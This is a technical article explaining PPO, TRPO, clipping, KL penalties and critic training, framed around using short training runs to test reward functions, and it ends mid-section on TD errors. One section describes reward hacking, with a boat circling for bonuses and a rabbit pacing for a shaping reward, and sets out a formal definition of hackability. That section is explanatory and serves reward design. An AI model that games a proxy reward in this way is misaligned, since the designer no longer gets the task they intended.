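# Proximal policy optimisation and its use in testing reward functions

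## Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions that score highly under a reward function. The reward function is a rule, written by the designer, that gives a number for each step of behaviour. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI presented PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler alternative to an earlier method, trust region policy optimisation. PPO has since become one of the standard ways to train controllers for robots and virtual characters.

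Most people run PPO to get a trained controller, but the same run also tests the reward function. Designers often cannot tell from reading a reward function which behaviour will score best under it. They can find out with little compute by training a policy briefly in a small simulated environment.

### The vocabulary, on four squares

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a rabbit on a two-by-two grid. The rabbit starts in square A. Square B is east of A, and square D, north of B, has a carrot that gives a reward of +10. Square C, north of A, has a hazard that gives −100. Other moves give 0. Suppose that an episode (one attempt from start to finish) ends when the rabbit reaches the carrot or the hazard.

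The rabbit is the agent and the grid is its environment. The state is all the information relevant to the next move, which here is the square the rabbit occupies. A robot with a camera gets only a partial observation of the state. The same algorithms still run on observations, but they usually perform somewhat worse. The policy maps what the agent observes to probabilities over actions. The rabbit's policy in A is to go east with probability 0.9 and north with probability 0.1, and in B it is always to go north. A rollout is the sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded while running the current policy.

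The agent receives a reward, which is a single number, at each step. *Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course describes the agent's goal as maximising cumulative reward, or return. Most work discounts the return by multiplying each reward by a factor gamma for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\, R_{t+1+k}$$

Here R is the reward at a step and k counts the steps of delay, so the first reward keeps its full value. With gamma at 0.9, the route from A through B to the carrot has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The step north into the hazard has a return of −100. Gamma also sets how far ahead rewards matter. A reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − gamma), which is 10 when gamma is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

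The average return from A under the policy is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.9. The critic is a second network that learns to predict this average from the returns in the rollouts. An action's advantage is its return minus the critic's prediction. If the critic is accurate, going east from A has an advantage of 9 − (−1.9) = 10.9, and going north has an advantage of −100 − (−1.9) = −98.1. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages sum to zero, because the critic's prediction is the weighted average of the two returns.

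### The policy gradient

PPO belongs to a family of methods that improve the policy by gradient ascent: they estimate which small change to the network's weights would raise the expected return fastest, and make that change. The rule is short. Raise the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its advantage. With θ for the weights and π for the policy, the estimate over a batch of experience is

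$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where N is the number of sampled steps, and s, a and  are the state, the action and the estimated advantage at each of them. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and an action with a negative one becomes less likely.

It is not obvious that this should work, because the return depends on the environment, and nobody has a formula for the environment to differentiate. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the Spinning Up chapter on policy optimisation, gives the derivation. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out:

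$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Multiplying this by the trajectory's return and averaging over trajectories gives the gradient of the expected return. Two refinements then turn the return into the advantage. First, the method leaves out rewards earned before an action, because the action cannot have caused them and they only add noise. Second, it subtracts the critic's prediction, which reduces the variance. This leaves the average gradient unchanged because the prediction depends only on the state.

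In the rabbit example, suppose one parameter θ sets the probability p of going east from A, through the usual S-shaped function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for a move east and −p for a move north. At p = 0.9, a sampled move east contributes 0.1 × 10.9 = 1.09, and a sampled move north contributes −0.9 × (−98.1) = 88.29. Both increase the probability of going east. Their average, weighted by probability, is 9.81, which is the slope of the expected return with respect to θ. But any one episode yields either 1.09 or 88.29, both far from 9.81, which is why policy gradient methods need large batches.

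### Limiting the size of an update

Schulman and colleagues report that taking many gradient steps on each batch of rollouts often produces destructively large updates. They call the practice "not well-justified", although it would reduce the time spent collecting rollouts.

The four-square example shows how. Suppose a batch holds ten episodes and the rabbit went east from A in all of them, which happens about a third of the time at p = 0.9. Every return is 9. If the critic is still poorly trained and values A at 9.5, far above the true average of −1.9, each move east has an estimated advantage of −0.5, and the gradient lowers the probability of going east. One small step does little harm. But the batch contains no visit to the hazard at C to counter this, so every further step on the same ten episodes lowers the probability again, and the steps grow as p falls. The objective climbs without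 limit while the rabbit's policy drifts towards walking into C every time. A fresh rollout would probably have stopped this early, because at p = 0.9 a single episode through C contributes almost 99 to the gradient in favour of going east, while each sampled move east contributes only 0.05 against it.

According to OpenAI, the loss on a batch has no connection to performance after the first step, and driving it down usually ruins the policy. A falling loss curve, which would be a sign of progress in ordinary supervised learning, therefore gives no information about the return.

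A batch also contains only the states that the old policy visited, while an updated policy may visit a different mix. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from an exact formula for the return of a new policy, in which the old policy's advantages are averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Its surrogate objective keeps the old policy's mix of states and adjusts only for the change in action probabilities. It multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio, which is the probability of the sampled action under the updated policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. For a very small step, the surrogate and the true return change at the same rate, but this gives no guidance on how large a step is safe. The paper then proves that the true return is at least the surrogate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence, in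 any state, between the old policy and the new. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) With gamma at 0.99, the constant is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a penalty of that weight is nearly useless in practice because it permits only tiny steps.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the practical algorithm in the same paper, replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence at or below a fixed amount, which was 0.01 in all the paper's robot experiments. This requires second-order optimisation, which uses the curvature of the KL divergence as well as the slope of the objective. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic, finds the direction of the step with the conjugate gradient method,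 then shortens the step until the limit holds. On simulated hopping and walking robots, TRPO learned to move forward, while the closest earlier method, which used a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the limit, did not.

PPO aims at the same effect with ordinary gradient steps. Schulman and colleagues considered TRPO relatively complicated, and it did not work with some common network designs, such as a policy and critic that share weights. Plain gradient ascent with a fixed KL penalty was not enough either, since no single coefficient suits every problem or even every stage of one run. Their main proposal was to clip the probability ratio in the objective, so that moving the ratio outside a narrow range around 1 does not increase the objective further. They compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task using different random seeds and a million training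 steps per run. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, clipping scored 0.82 at its best setting, and the fixed penalties scored between 0.62 and 0.72. With no limit at all, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, although it was negative only because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah.

### Training reward, task metric and reward hacking

These methods optimise whatever number the reward function returns, which may not reflect what the designer wants. Checking whether it does requires two separate quantities. The training reward is the function given to PPO. The task metric is an independent measure of what the designer wants, such as the share of episodes in which the rabbit gets its carrot. Many papers call the first the proxy reward and the second the true reward.

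Reward hacking, informally, is scoring well on the training reward while doing badly on the task metric. For example, a boat in a racing game might circle to collect bonus items and never follow the course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the designer did not intend. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a glitch or an unstated assumption in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. The first kind usually calls for a new reward and the second for a fix to the simulator.

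The rabbit can also hack its reward. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by adding a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for an intermediate step. The rabbit now gets +3 each time it enters B. Going straight to the carrot gives a return of 3 + 9 = 12, but walking back and forth between A and B for ever gives about 15.8, even though the rabbit never eats the carrot.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

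$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

So some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

This test is strict, because a reward can fail it even when its best policy is the intended one. If the rabbit's bonus is cut to +1, the intended straight route has the highest return, at 10 compared with about 5.3 for pacing. But the reward is still hackable against "reach the carrot". The original policy gets the carrot 90 per cent of the time and the hazard otherwise, for an average return of −1. Switching from it to pacing raises the training reward but lowers the carrot rate from 90 per cent to zero.

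Small differences in reward values can determine whether a training reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms. If the owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, a training reward of 1 per room is unhackable. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the same training reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less to the owner.

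"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over the set of all policies that choose actions with some randomness, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds for near-optimal policies alone and for nearly deterministic policies alone. For a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. PPO trains the kind of randomised policy that the theorem covers, so almost any training reward that differs from the task metric in a way that matters will count as hackable.

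The label is therefore a weak guide to whether hacking will occur in practice. The definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the training reward while lowering the task metric, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to make that change. It is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases in which a behaviour that training would never reach does well on the task metric and poorly on the training reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for empirical work on when hacking occurs. The direct way to test a particular reward in a particular environment is to train a policy on it and check whether the policy hacks it.

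### Why PPO suits reward experiments

PPO needs only a simulator it can run and a reward, given as one number per step. Computing the policy gradient does not require differentiating the environment or the reward function, because the reward enters only as a weight on log-probabilities. A designer can therefore write the reward as any piece of code, including thresholds, counters and if-statements, and change it without changing the algorithm.

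PPO is also on-policy, so each batch comes from the policy currently in training. The rollouts used for each update therefore also show the behaviour that the reward is producing at that stage. However, the policy usually becomes less random as training goes on, and OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the course's page on the algorithm, warns that the policy can get stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

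The same method works for discrete and continuous actions. For a discrete choice, such as the rabbit's compass directions, the network outputs a probability for each option. For a continuous action, such as the torque on a robot's joint, it outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws the action from that curve. In both cases the update needs only the log-probability of the action taken, so a designer can keep the same training loop when moving from a gridworld to a simulated robot.

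## The clipped objective

PPO repeatedly collects a batch of rollouts with the current policy, takes many gradient steps on that batch, then discards it. After the first step, the policy already differs from the one that collected the batch. Clipping the objective discourages the later steps from moving the policy far from the one that collected the batch.

The probability ratio measures how far each action has moved. The program stores an action's probability when the policy samples it, and at every later gradient step it divides the current probability by the stored one:

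$$r_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

A ratio of 1.4 means the action has become 40 per cent more likely since the rollout, and 0.6 means 40 per cent less likely. For continuous actions, the formula uses the height of the policy's bell curve at the action taken.

TRPO's surrogate objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Schulman and colleagues kept that product and added a second version of it, in which the ratio cannot leave the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For each sampled step the objective takes the smaller of the two, and then averages over the batch:

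$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big(r_i\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

The clip function returns the ratio if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. The clip range ε is often 0.2. The advantages come from the rewards and the critic and normally stay fixed while PPO trains on a batch, so a gradient step can change this objective only through the ratios.

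### Ratio and advantage, case by case

If the clip range is 0.2 and an action had a probability of 0.25 when the policy sampled it, its ratio is inside the range as long as its new probability is between 0.20 and 0.30. The table shows the objective for this action at three new probabilities, with advantages of +2 and −2.

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient |
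|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.12 | +2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 | flows |
| 0.28 | 1.12 | −2 | −2.24 | −2.24 | −2.24 | flows |
| 0.35 | 1.4 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| 0.35 | 1.4 | −2 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | flows |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | +2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | flows |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |

At 0.28 the two terms are equal and the clip has no effect. The gradient raises the action's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

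At a probability of 0.35 with an advantage of +2, a good action has already become 40 per cent more likely. The clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, which is smaller than the unclipped term of 2.8, so the objective is 2.4. It would still be 2.4 at a probability of 0.5 or 0.9, so the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −2, the same probability means that the policy has made a bad action more likely. The unclipped term, −2.8, is now the smaller one, and the gradient pushes the probability back down.

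If the probability falls to 0.15, the ratio is 0.6, and clipping affects the negative advantage instead of the positive one. With an advantage of +2, a good action has become less likely, so the objective is the unclipped 1.2 and the gradient raises the probability. With an advantage of −2, a bad action has already become 40 per cent less likely. The objective stays at −1.6 however much further the probability falls, so the gradient is zero. An advantage of zero contributes nothing at any ratio.

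The clip removes a sample's gradient only when the probability ratio has already moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. OpenAI uses an equivalent form of the objective that makes this easier to see. It caps each sample's contribution at (1 + ε) times the advantage if the advantage is positive and (1 − ε) times the advantage if it is negative. In the example, the caps are 2.4 and −1.6. There is no lower limit, so if the action with an advantage of −2 reached a ratio of 3, it would contribute −6 and keep its full gradient.

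The formula uses the "min" so that the objective has no floor. With the clipped term alone, the objective for a bad action at 0.35 would be stuck at −2.4, and no gradient would correct the mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this simpler version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

Without a limit, repeated steps on the rabbit's unlucky batch of ten moves east kept lowering the probability of going east from its starting value of 0.9. With a clip range of 0.2, the incentive to lower it further disappears once it reaches 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. PPO then collects a new batch. At 0.72, the chance that ten more episodes all miss the hazard is only about 4 per cent, so the new batch will almost certainly include an episode that hits it, which pushes the probability of going east back up.

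Because the limit is on a ratio, it treats rare and common actions very differently. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, notes that at a clip range of 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012. For an action with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never limits its increase. *BandPO* (2026) describes both problems and argues that fixed limits cut off promising rare actions too early.

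The ratio limit could matter in a short run that tests a reward, since behaviour that exploits a flaw may be rare at first. If each update raised an action's probability by exactly 20 per cent, going from 0.001 to 0.1 would take 26 updates, and the policy would have to keep sampling the action throughout. How much the limit matters in practice is less clear. In *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, replacing it with a limit on the absolute change in probability raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 0.858 to 0.869, a gain no larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.011.

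### The first step on a batch

When PPO starts on a new batch, the policy has not yet changed, so every ratio is exactly 1. This value is in the middle of the clip range, where the clipped and unclipped terms are equal, so clipping cannot affect the first gradient step. The gradient of a ratio equals the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, so at a ratio of 1 the gradient of the clipped objective is the ordinary policy gradient.

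Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the clip does not stop the first gradient step on each batch from being too long. The size of that step depends on the optimiser and on how steep the objective is. An implementation that took only one step per batch would therefore get no benefit from the clip.

Large language-model systems are an exception because one program often generates the text and another trains the network, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that if the stored probabilities come from the generating program, the ratios do not start at 1, and clipping can stop some samples from contributing to the update before any learning has happened. A small simulated environment that uses one network for both jobs does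 not have this problem.

### Why the policy can still move too far

The clip can take effect from the second step onwards, but it only removes an incentive. A sample whose ratio is outside the range stops contributing to the gradient, so nothing pulls the ratio back in. For example, if one long step takes a ratio from 1.1 to 2, the objective does not push it back down.

Other samples can also push a clipped ratio further from 1. All the samples share the same network weights, so a step that raises the probability of one action in one state usually changes the probabilities in similar states too. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio away from 1, a small enough step will push that ratio further out. They checked a million samples from their test tasks, and this condition held for 25 to 45 per cent of them, depending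 on the task. Optimisers with momentum, which keep moving partly in the direction of earlier steps, can add to the effect.

The policy can also change greatly while every ratio stays in range, because a ratio covers only the sampled action. Suppose three actions had probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the policy sampled the first. If the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.749 and 0.001, the ratio is still 1, but the third action's probability has fallen so far that the KL divergence from the old policy to the new is about 1.18, more than a hundred times TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, or with a Gaussian (bell-curve) policy, the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large while the sampled action's ratio stays inside the clip range.

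Measurements on simulated robots confirm that ratios move outside the clip range. Wang and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks with a clip range of 0.2. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), Sun, Kurin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Ant with a clip range of 0.1 and found ratios from about 0.007 to about 4.5. The spread grew as they took more passes through each batch.

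The average policy change can stay moderate even when a few ratios are extreme. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clip range on a simulated humanoid, but in their well-tuned runs the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed about as small as TRPO's. So a few ratios far outside the range do not by themselves mean a run has gone wrong.

### Limits based on KL divergence

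The 2017 paper also proposed a version of PPO without a clip, which OpenAI calls PPO-Penalty. It subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the surrogate:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ r_i\,\hat A_i - \beta\, \text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_i),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_i)\big]\Big]$$

The algorithm adjusts β during training to keep the KL divergence per update near a target chosen by the designer. After each batch, it measures the actual divergence. If this is more than 1.5 times the target, the algorithm doubles β for the next update, and if it is below the target divided by 1.5, the algorithm halves β. With a target of 0.01, the thresholds are 0.015 and about 0.0067. Schulman and colleagues report that an update occasionally misses the target by a wide margin, but that β adjusts quickly and its starting value hardly matters.

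The penalty does not restrain the first step on a batch either, because the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at that point. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that, unlike the clip, the penalty produces a large gradient in the opposite direction after a step that is too long, which forces the policy back towards the old one before the next batch. The paper also constructs a simple problem with discrete actions in which the clipped version fails and the KL-penalised version does not.

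A safeguard that takes less computation is to keep the clip and stop early. For each action in the batch, the program subtracts the log of its new probability from the log of its old one, then averages the differences to estimate the KL divergence. If the average exceeds a threshold, PPO takes no more gradient steps on that batch. OpenAI's teaching implementation allows up to 80 steps per batch and has a default KL setting of 0.01 for this purpose. The check comes after each step, so it cannot undo a step that was too large, but it prevents the policy from drifting further on the same data.

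Sun and colleagues found that adding early stopping to ordinary clipped PPO significantly improved results on four simulated robots, including Ant and the humanoid. They then removed the clip and stopped training on each batch when the average distance of the ratios from 1 exceeded 0.25. With five runs per task, this version beat clipped PPO by a wide margin on Ant, a two-legged walker and two humanoid tasks. It seems that PPO needs some way to stop training on a batch in time, and that the clip is only one candidate.

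However, an average can miss rare, large changes. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that a few extreme ratios can destabilise training even when the KL divergence is small. For example, if an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the other actions shrink in proportion, its ratio is 10, but the KL divergence in that state is only about 0.007. A KL limit of 0.01 would allow this change, while the clip would have removed the incentive to raise the probability beyond 0.0012.

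### The 2017 comparison

The clip became the standard choice largely because of the original paper's comparison on seven simulated robot tasks. The table gives the score for each setting over the last 100 episodes of each run, on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result.

| Objective | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No clip or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clip | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
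| Clip | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | best of four values of β | 0.72 |

The difference in score between limiting the policy update and not limiting it is large, even allowing for the effect of half cheetah on the average. The evidence for the clip over the KL penalty is much weaker. The best clip setting scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty setting, but a clip range of 0.3 scored lower than that penalty setting. Three seeds per task is few for a difference this small, and the same runs were used both to choose each method's best setting and to score it.

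All the objectives used the same learning rate and number of passes through each batch, so the comparison shows only that removing the limit badly hurts performance at those settings. An unclipped version might do well with different settings.

### How much the clip contributes

Engstrom and colleagues tested that directly. They noticed the standard PPO code contained nine features that the PPO paper mentioned only briefly or not at all. These included normalising the observations, gradually lowering the learning rate during training, initialising the network with a particular kind of random weights, and scaling the rewards. TRPO's usual code had none of these, so earlier comparisons of the two algorithms could not separate the effect of the clip from that of the extra features.

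To separate them, they trained PPO and TRPO each with and without the extra features, and also trained PPO with the features but without the clip. They tuned the settings of each version separately and trained at least 80 agents for every estimate. These were the average rewards:

| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
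| PPO with the features but no clip | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

Standard PPO beats standard TRPO on all three robots, but most of that lead disappears when both algorithms have the same features. When both have them, PPO scores 242 higher on the walker and 47 higher on the hopper, but 224 lower on the humanoid. When neither does, PPO is slightly behind on the walker and about 90 to 100 ahead on the other two. Adding the features raised every score by between 132 and 557. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the features explain most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

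PPO without the clip also did far better than the 2017 score of −0.39 would suggest. On all three robots, it beat the clipped version that lacked the extra features. It scored slightly higher than full PPO on the humanoid but lower on the other two. The search selected a policy learning rate between five and eight times lower without the clip than with it, which helps to explain these results. Unclipped PPO can apparently work if it takes much smaller steps. If so, the clip's main benefit is to allow a higher learning rate, which is useful to anyone who does not want to tune each run separately.

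The search also picked the best combination of extra features for unclipped PPO and for the improved TRPO, while standard PPO had to use its usual set. That gives the two alternatives some advantage.

Two programs that both implement PPO may give different results when used to test the same reward function. Some of their extra features change the reward that reaches the algorithm, for instance by limiting it to between −10 and 10.

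### The clip as a KL penalty

Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, approach the question from the mathematics. They prove that the gradient of the clipped objective equals the gradient of a surrogate with a KL term, provided that each sample has its own coefficient. Their surrogate for one sample is

$$r_i\,\hat A_i + \beta_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here the log-probability stands in for the KL divergence, because averaging it over sampled actions gives an estimate of the negative KL divergence, up to a constant. The program computes β from the current ratio and advantage, then treats it as a fixed number when it takes the gradient. The effect of the extra term is to replace the sample's advantage with

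$$\hat A_i + \frac{\beta_i}{r_i}$$

β is zero when the clip leaves the sample's gradient unchanged, and minus the ratio times the advantage when the clip sets it to zero. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1.4 and an advantage of +2, β is −2.8, and the effective advantage is 2 − 2.8/1.4 = 0. With a ratio of 0.6 and an advantage of −2, β is 1.2, and the effective advantage is −2 + 1.2/0.6 = 0. The two gradients therefore agree for every sample, at every step, except on the boundary of the clip range, where the objective has a kink.

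The proof is short, and how much it establishes is open to question, because the coefficient is whatever number cancels the gradient. The coefficient is also negative when a good action has become too likely, whereas an ordinary KL penalty always has a positive one. So the result does not mean that clipping limits the KL divergence, and the policy can still drift in all the ways that Wang and colleagues describe.

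The clipped version of PPO restrains only the samples that have gone too far, while the ordinary penalty version applies one coefficient to the whole batch. A coefficient strong enough to restrain a few runaway samples therefore also holds back all the others.

Colletti and Holzinger's experiments fit this explanation. On the half cheetah, hopper and walker, which were also in the 2017 comparison, the ordinary KL penalties scored about as well as the clip over five seeds. On Ant, the clip reached an average return of 2193, while the adaptive penalty reached 159 and the fixed penalty 16. On the humanoid, the clip reached 660, the adaptive penalty 553 and the fixed penalty 342. The 2017 comparison included neither of these harder robots, so it may have understated the clip's advantage over a penalty. But Colletti and Holzinger chose the penalty settings on easier tasks, and searching for settings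 on Ant might close some of the gap there.

Together with the results of Engstrom and colleagues, this suggests that the clip has some benefit over a single penalty coefficient on hard tasks. But a low learning rate or early stopping can provide much of the same benefit.

### Changes to the clip since 2025

Most attempts to improve the objective have concerned samples that have moved too far in the right direction. *Directional-Clamp PPO* (Karpel, Sabach and colleagues, 2025) examined samples that had moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely. This was common on seven simulated robot tasks, where about 40 per cent of the ratios for actions with a positive advantage were below 1, and about 35 per cent of those for actions with a negative advantage were above 1. Some of this is unavoidable because advantages are noisy, samples are small and states share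 weights.

Ordinary PPO leaves the gradient unchanged in those cases. Directional-Clamp PPO increases it once a ratio has moved in the wrong direction by more than a chosen threshold. For instance, with a threshold of 0.2 and a doubled slope, the action with a ratio of 0.6 and an advantage of +2 would have an objective of 0.8 instead of 1.2, and twice the gradient pushing the ratio back towards 1. The paper proves that, if the gradients of the wrong-way samples broadly align, a small enough step on the new objective leaves such a ratio closer to 1 than a step on the old one would.

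The share of samples beyond the threshold fell by about a third. Average reward at the end of training rose by 38 per cent on the hopper and by 26 per cent on both a swimming robot and the humanoid. On the other four tasks it changed by between −1 and +3 per cent. These are averages over five seeds. The method has two extra settings to tune. Karpel and colleagues found that lowering the threshold, which penalises more of the wrong-way samples, made performance worse. They suggest that some wrong-way movement may help exploration. A high share of wrong-way ratios therefore does not by itself mean that something needs fixing.

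Trivedi and colleagues clip the square root of the ratio instead. With ε at 0.2, this allows ratios between 0.64 and 1.44 before the incentive to move further disappears. Over nine runs of 10 million steps on the humanoid, ordinary PPO stopped improving early and its ratios moved towards 1, while the new version kept learning. The paper's description of its clip as a firm bound on the ratio seems too strong, because the objective has the same "min" as PPO's and changes to the shared weights can still push a ratio out of range. At equal ε the new range is also wider than PPO's, which could account for some of the difference in results.

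### What theory establishes about clipping

Proofs about PPO have lagged well behind its use. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which studies language models, still describes the benefits of clipping as "not well understood theoretically". It bounds the number of samples that a simplified clipped PPO needs, provided that optimisation on each batch gets close enough to the best possible policy for that batch.

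*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) analyses an algorithm closer to what PPO programs run. It includes the clip, a critic that learns at the same time as the policy, and many steps on each batch. This is difficult to analyse because errors in the critic distort the policy's updates, and every change in the policy changes what the critic has to predict. The main theorem bounds two quantities together. The first is the average squared gradient of the true return, which is near zero when no small change to the policy would increase the return much. The second is the critic's distance from the best critic for the current policy.

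The theorem guarantees at most that training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which may be a poor local optimum. It also assumes that the KL divergence from the old policy stays below a fixed limit throughout each update. Clipping does not enforce this limit, so an implementation would need another control, such as carefully calibrated early stopping.

One term in the bound measures the distortion that clipping introduces, and it has an unexpected form. With κ for the KL budget, it is proportional to

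$$\kappa\left(1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

If the KL budget stays the same, reducing the clip range ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the squared factor from 36 to 121, which makes this part of the guarantee more than three times looser. A narrower range switches off more samples for the same amount of policy change, and the remaining gradient may then point in a different direction from the true one. Su and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an upper bound on the distortion, which need not grow in the same way. Their assumptions also exclude most neural-network policies as people train them in practice, along with the common practice of normalising advantages. The result is a reason not to assume that a smaller ε is safer, and to measure the KL divergence during a run whatever the clip range.

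## How the reward reaches the update

The clipped objective treats each sample's advantage as a fixed number. A PPO program puts the raw reward through several steps to produce that number, and some of them change which behaviour scores best. Wrapper code around the environment often rescales and clips the reward. The program then combines the processed rewards with the critic's predictions to estimate advantages, and usually normalises the advantages before computing the policy's loss. A training run therefore tests the reward function together with this processing.

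### Training the critic

The critic learns by ordinary regression. For every state in a batch, the program computes a target, which is an estimate of the return from that state. It then takes gradient steps that shrink the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the target. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues combine this error with the clipped objective and an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for keeping its action choices varied:

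$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - \frac{c_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_\theta(s_i) - V_i^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + \frac{c_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S[\pi_\theta](s_i)$$

V is the critic's prediction, S is the entropy of the policy in a state, and c₁ and c₂ are weights that the designer sets. If the policy and critic share network weights, the critic's error also changes the policy. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes that error about 100 times larger, so it can outweigh the policy's part of the gradient. Separate networks avoid this. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, and separate networks appeared to do better on four of the five.

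The standard PPO code also clips the critic. Engstrom and colleagues give the loss for one state as

$$\max\Big[(V_\theta - V^{\text{targ}})^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Once the critic's prediction has moved ε towards its target, moving further does not reduce the loss. The code uses the same ε as for the probability ratio, often 0.2, but here it is in units of return. If the critic starts at 0 and the true return is 100, moving 0.2 per batch would take 500 batches. A run of a million timesteps with 2,048 per batch has only 488. A single gradient step can overshoot the limit, so the critic may learn faster, but large rewards make the limit more restrictive. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clipping the critic hurt performance at every threshold they tried.

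### Temporal-difference errors and GAE

The return minus the critic's prediction is a noisy estimate of the advantage, because the return depends on every later action as well. The temporal-difference (TD) error looks only one step ahead:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the reward plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state, minus its prediction for the current state. If the critic is exact, the TD error equals the advantage on average and is much less noisy than the full return. If the critic overrates the next state, the action that led there gets too much credit.

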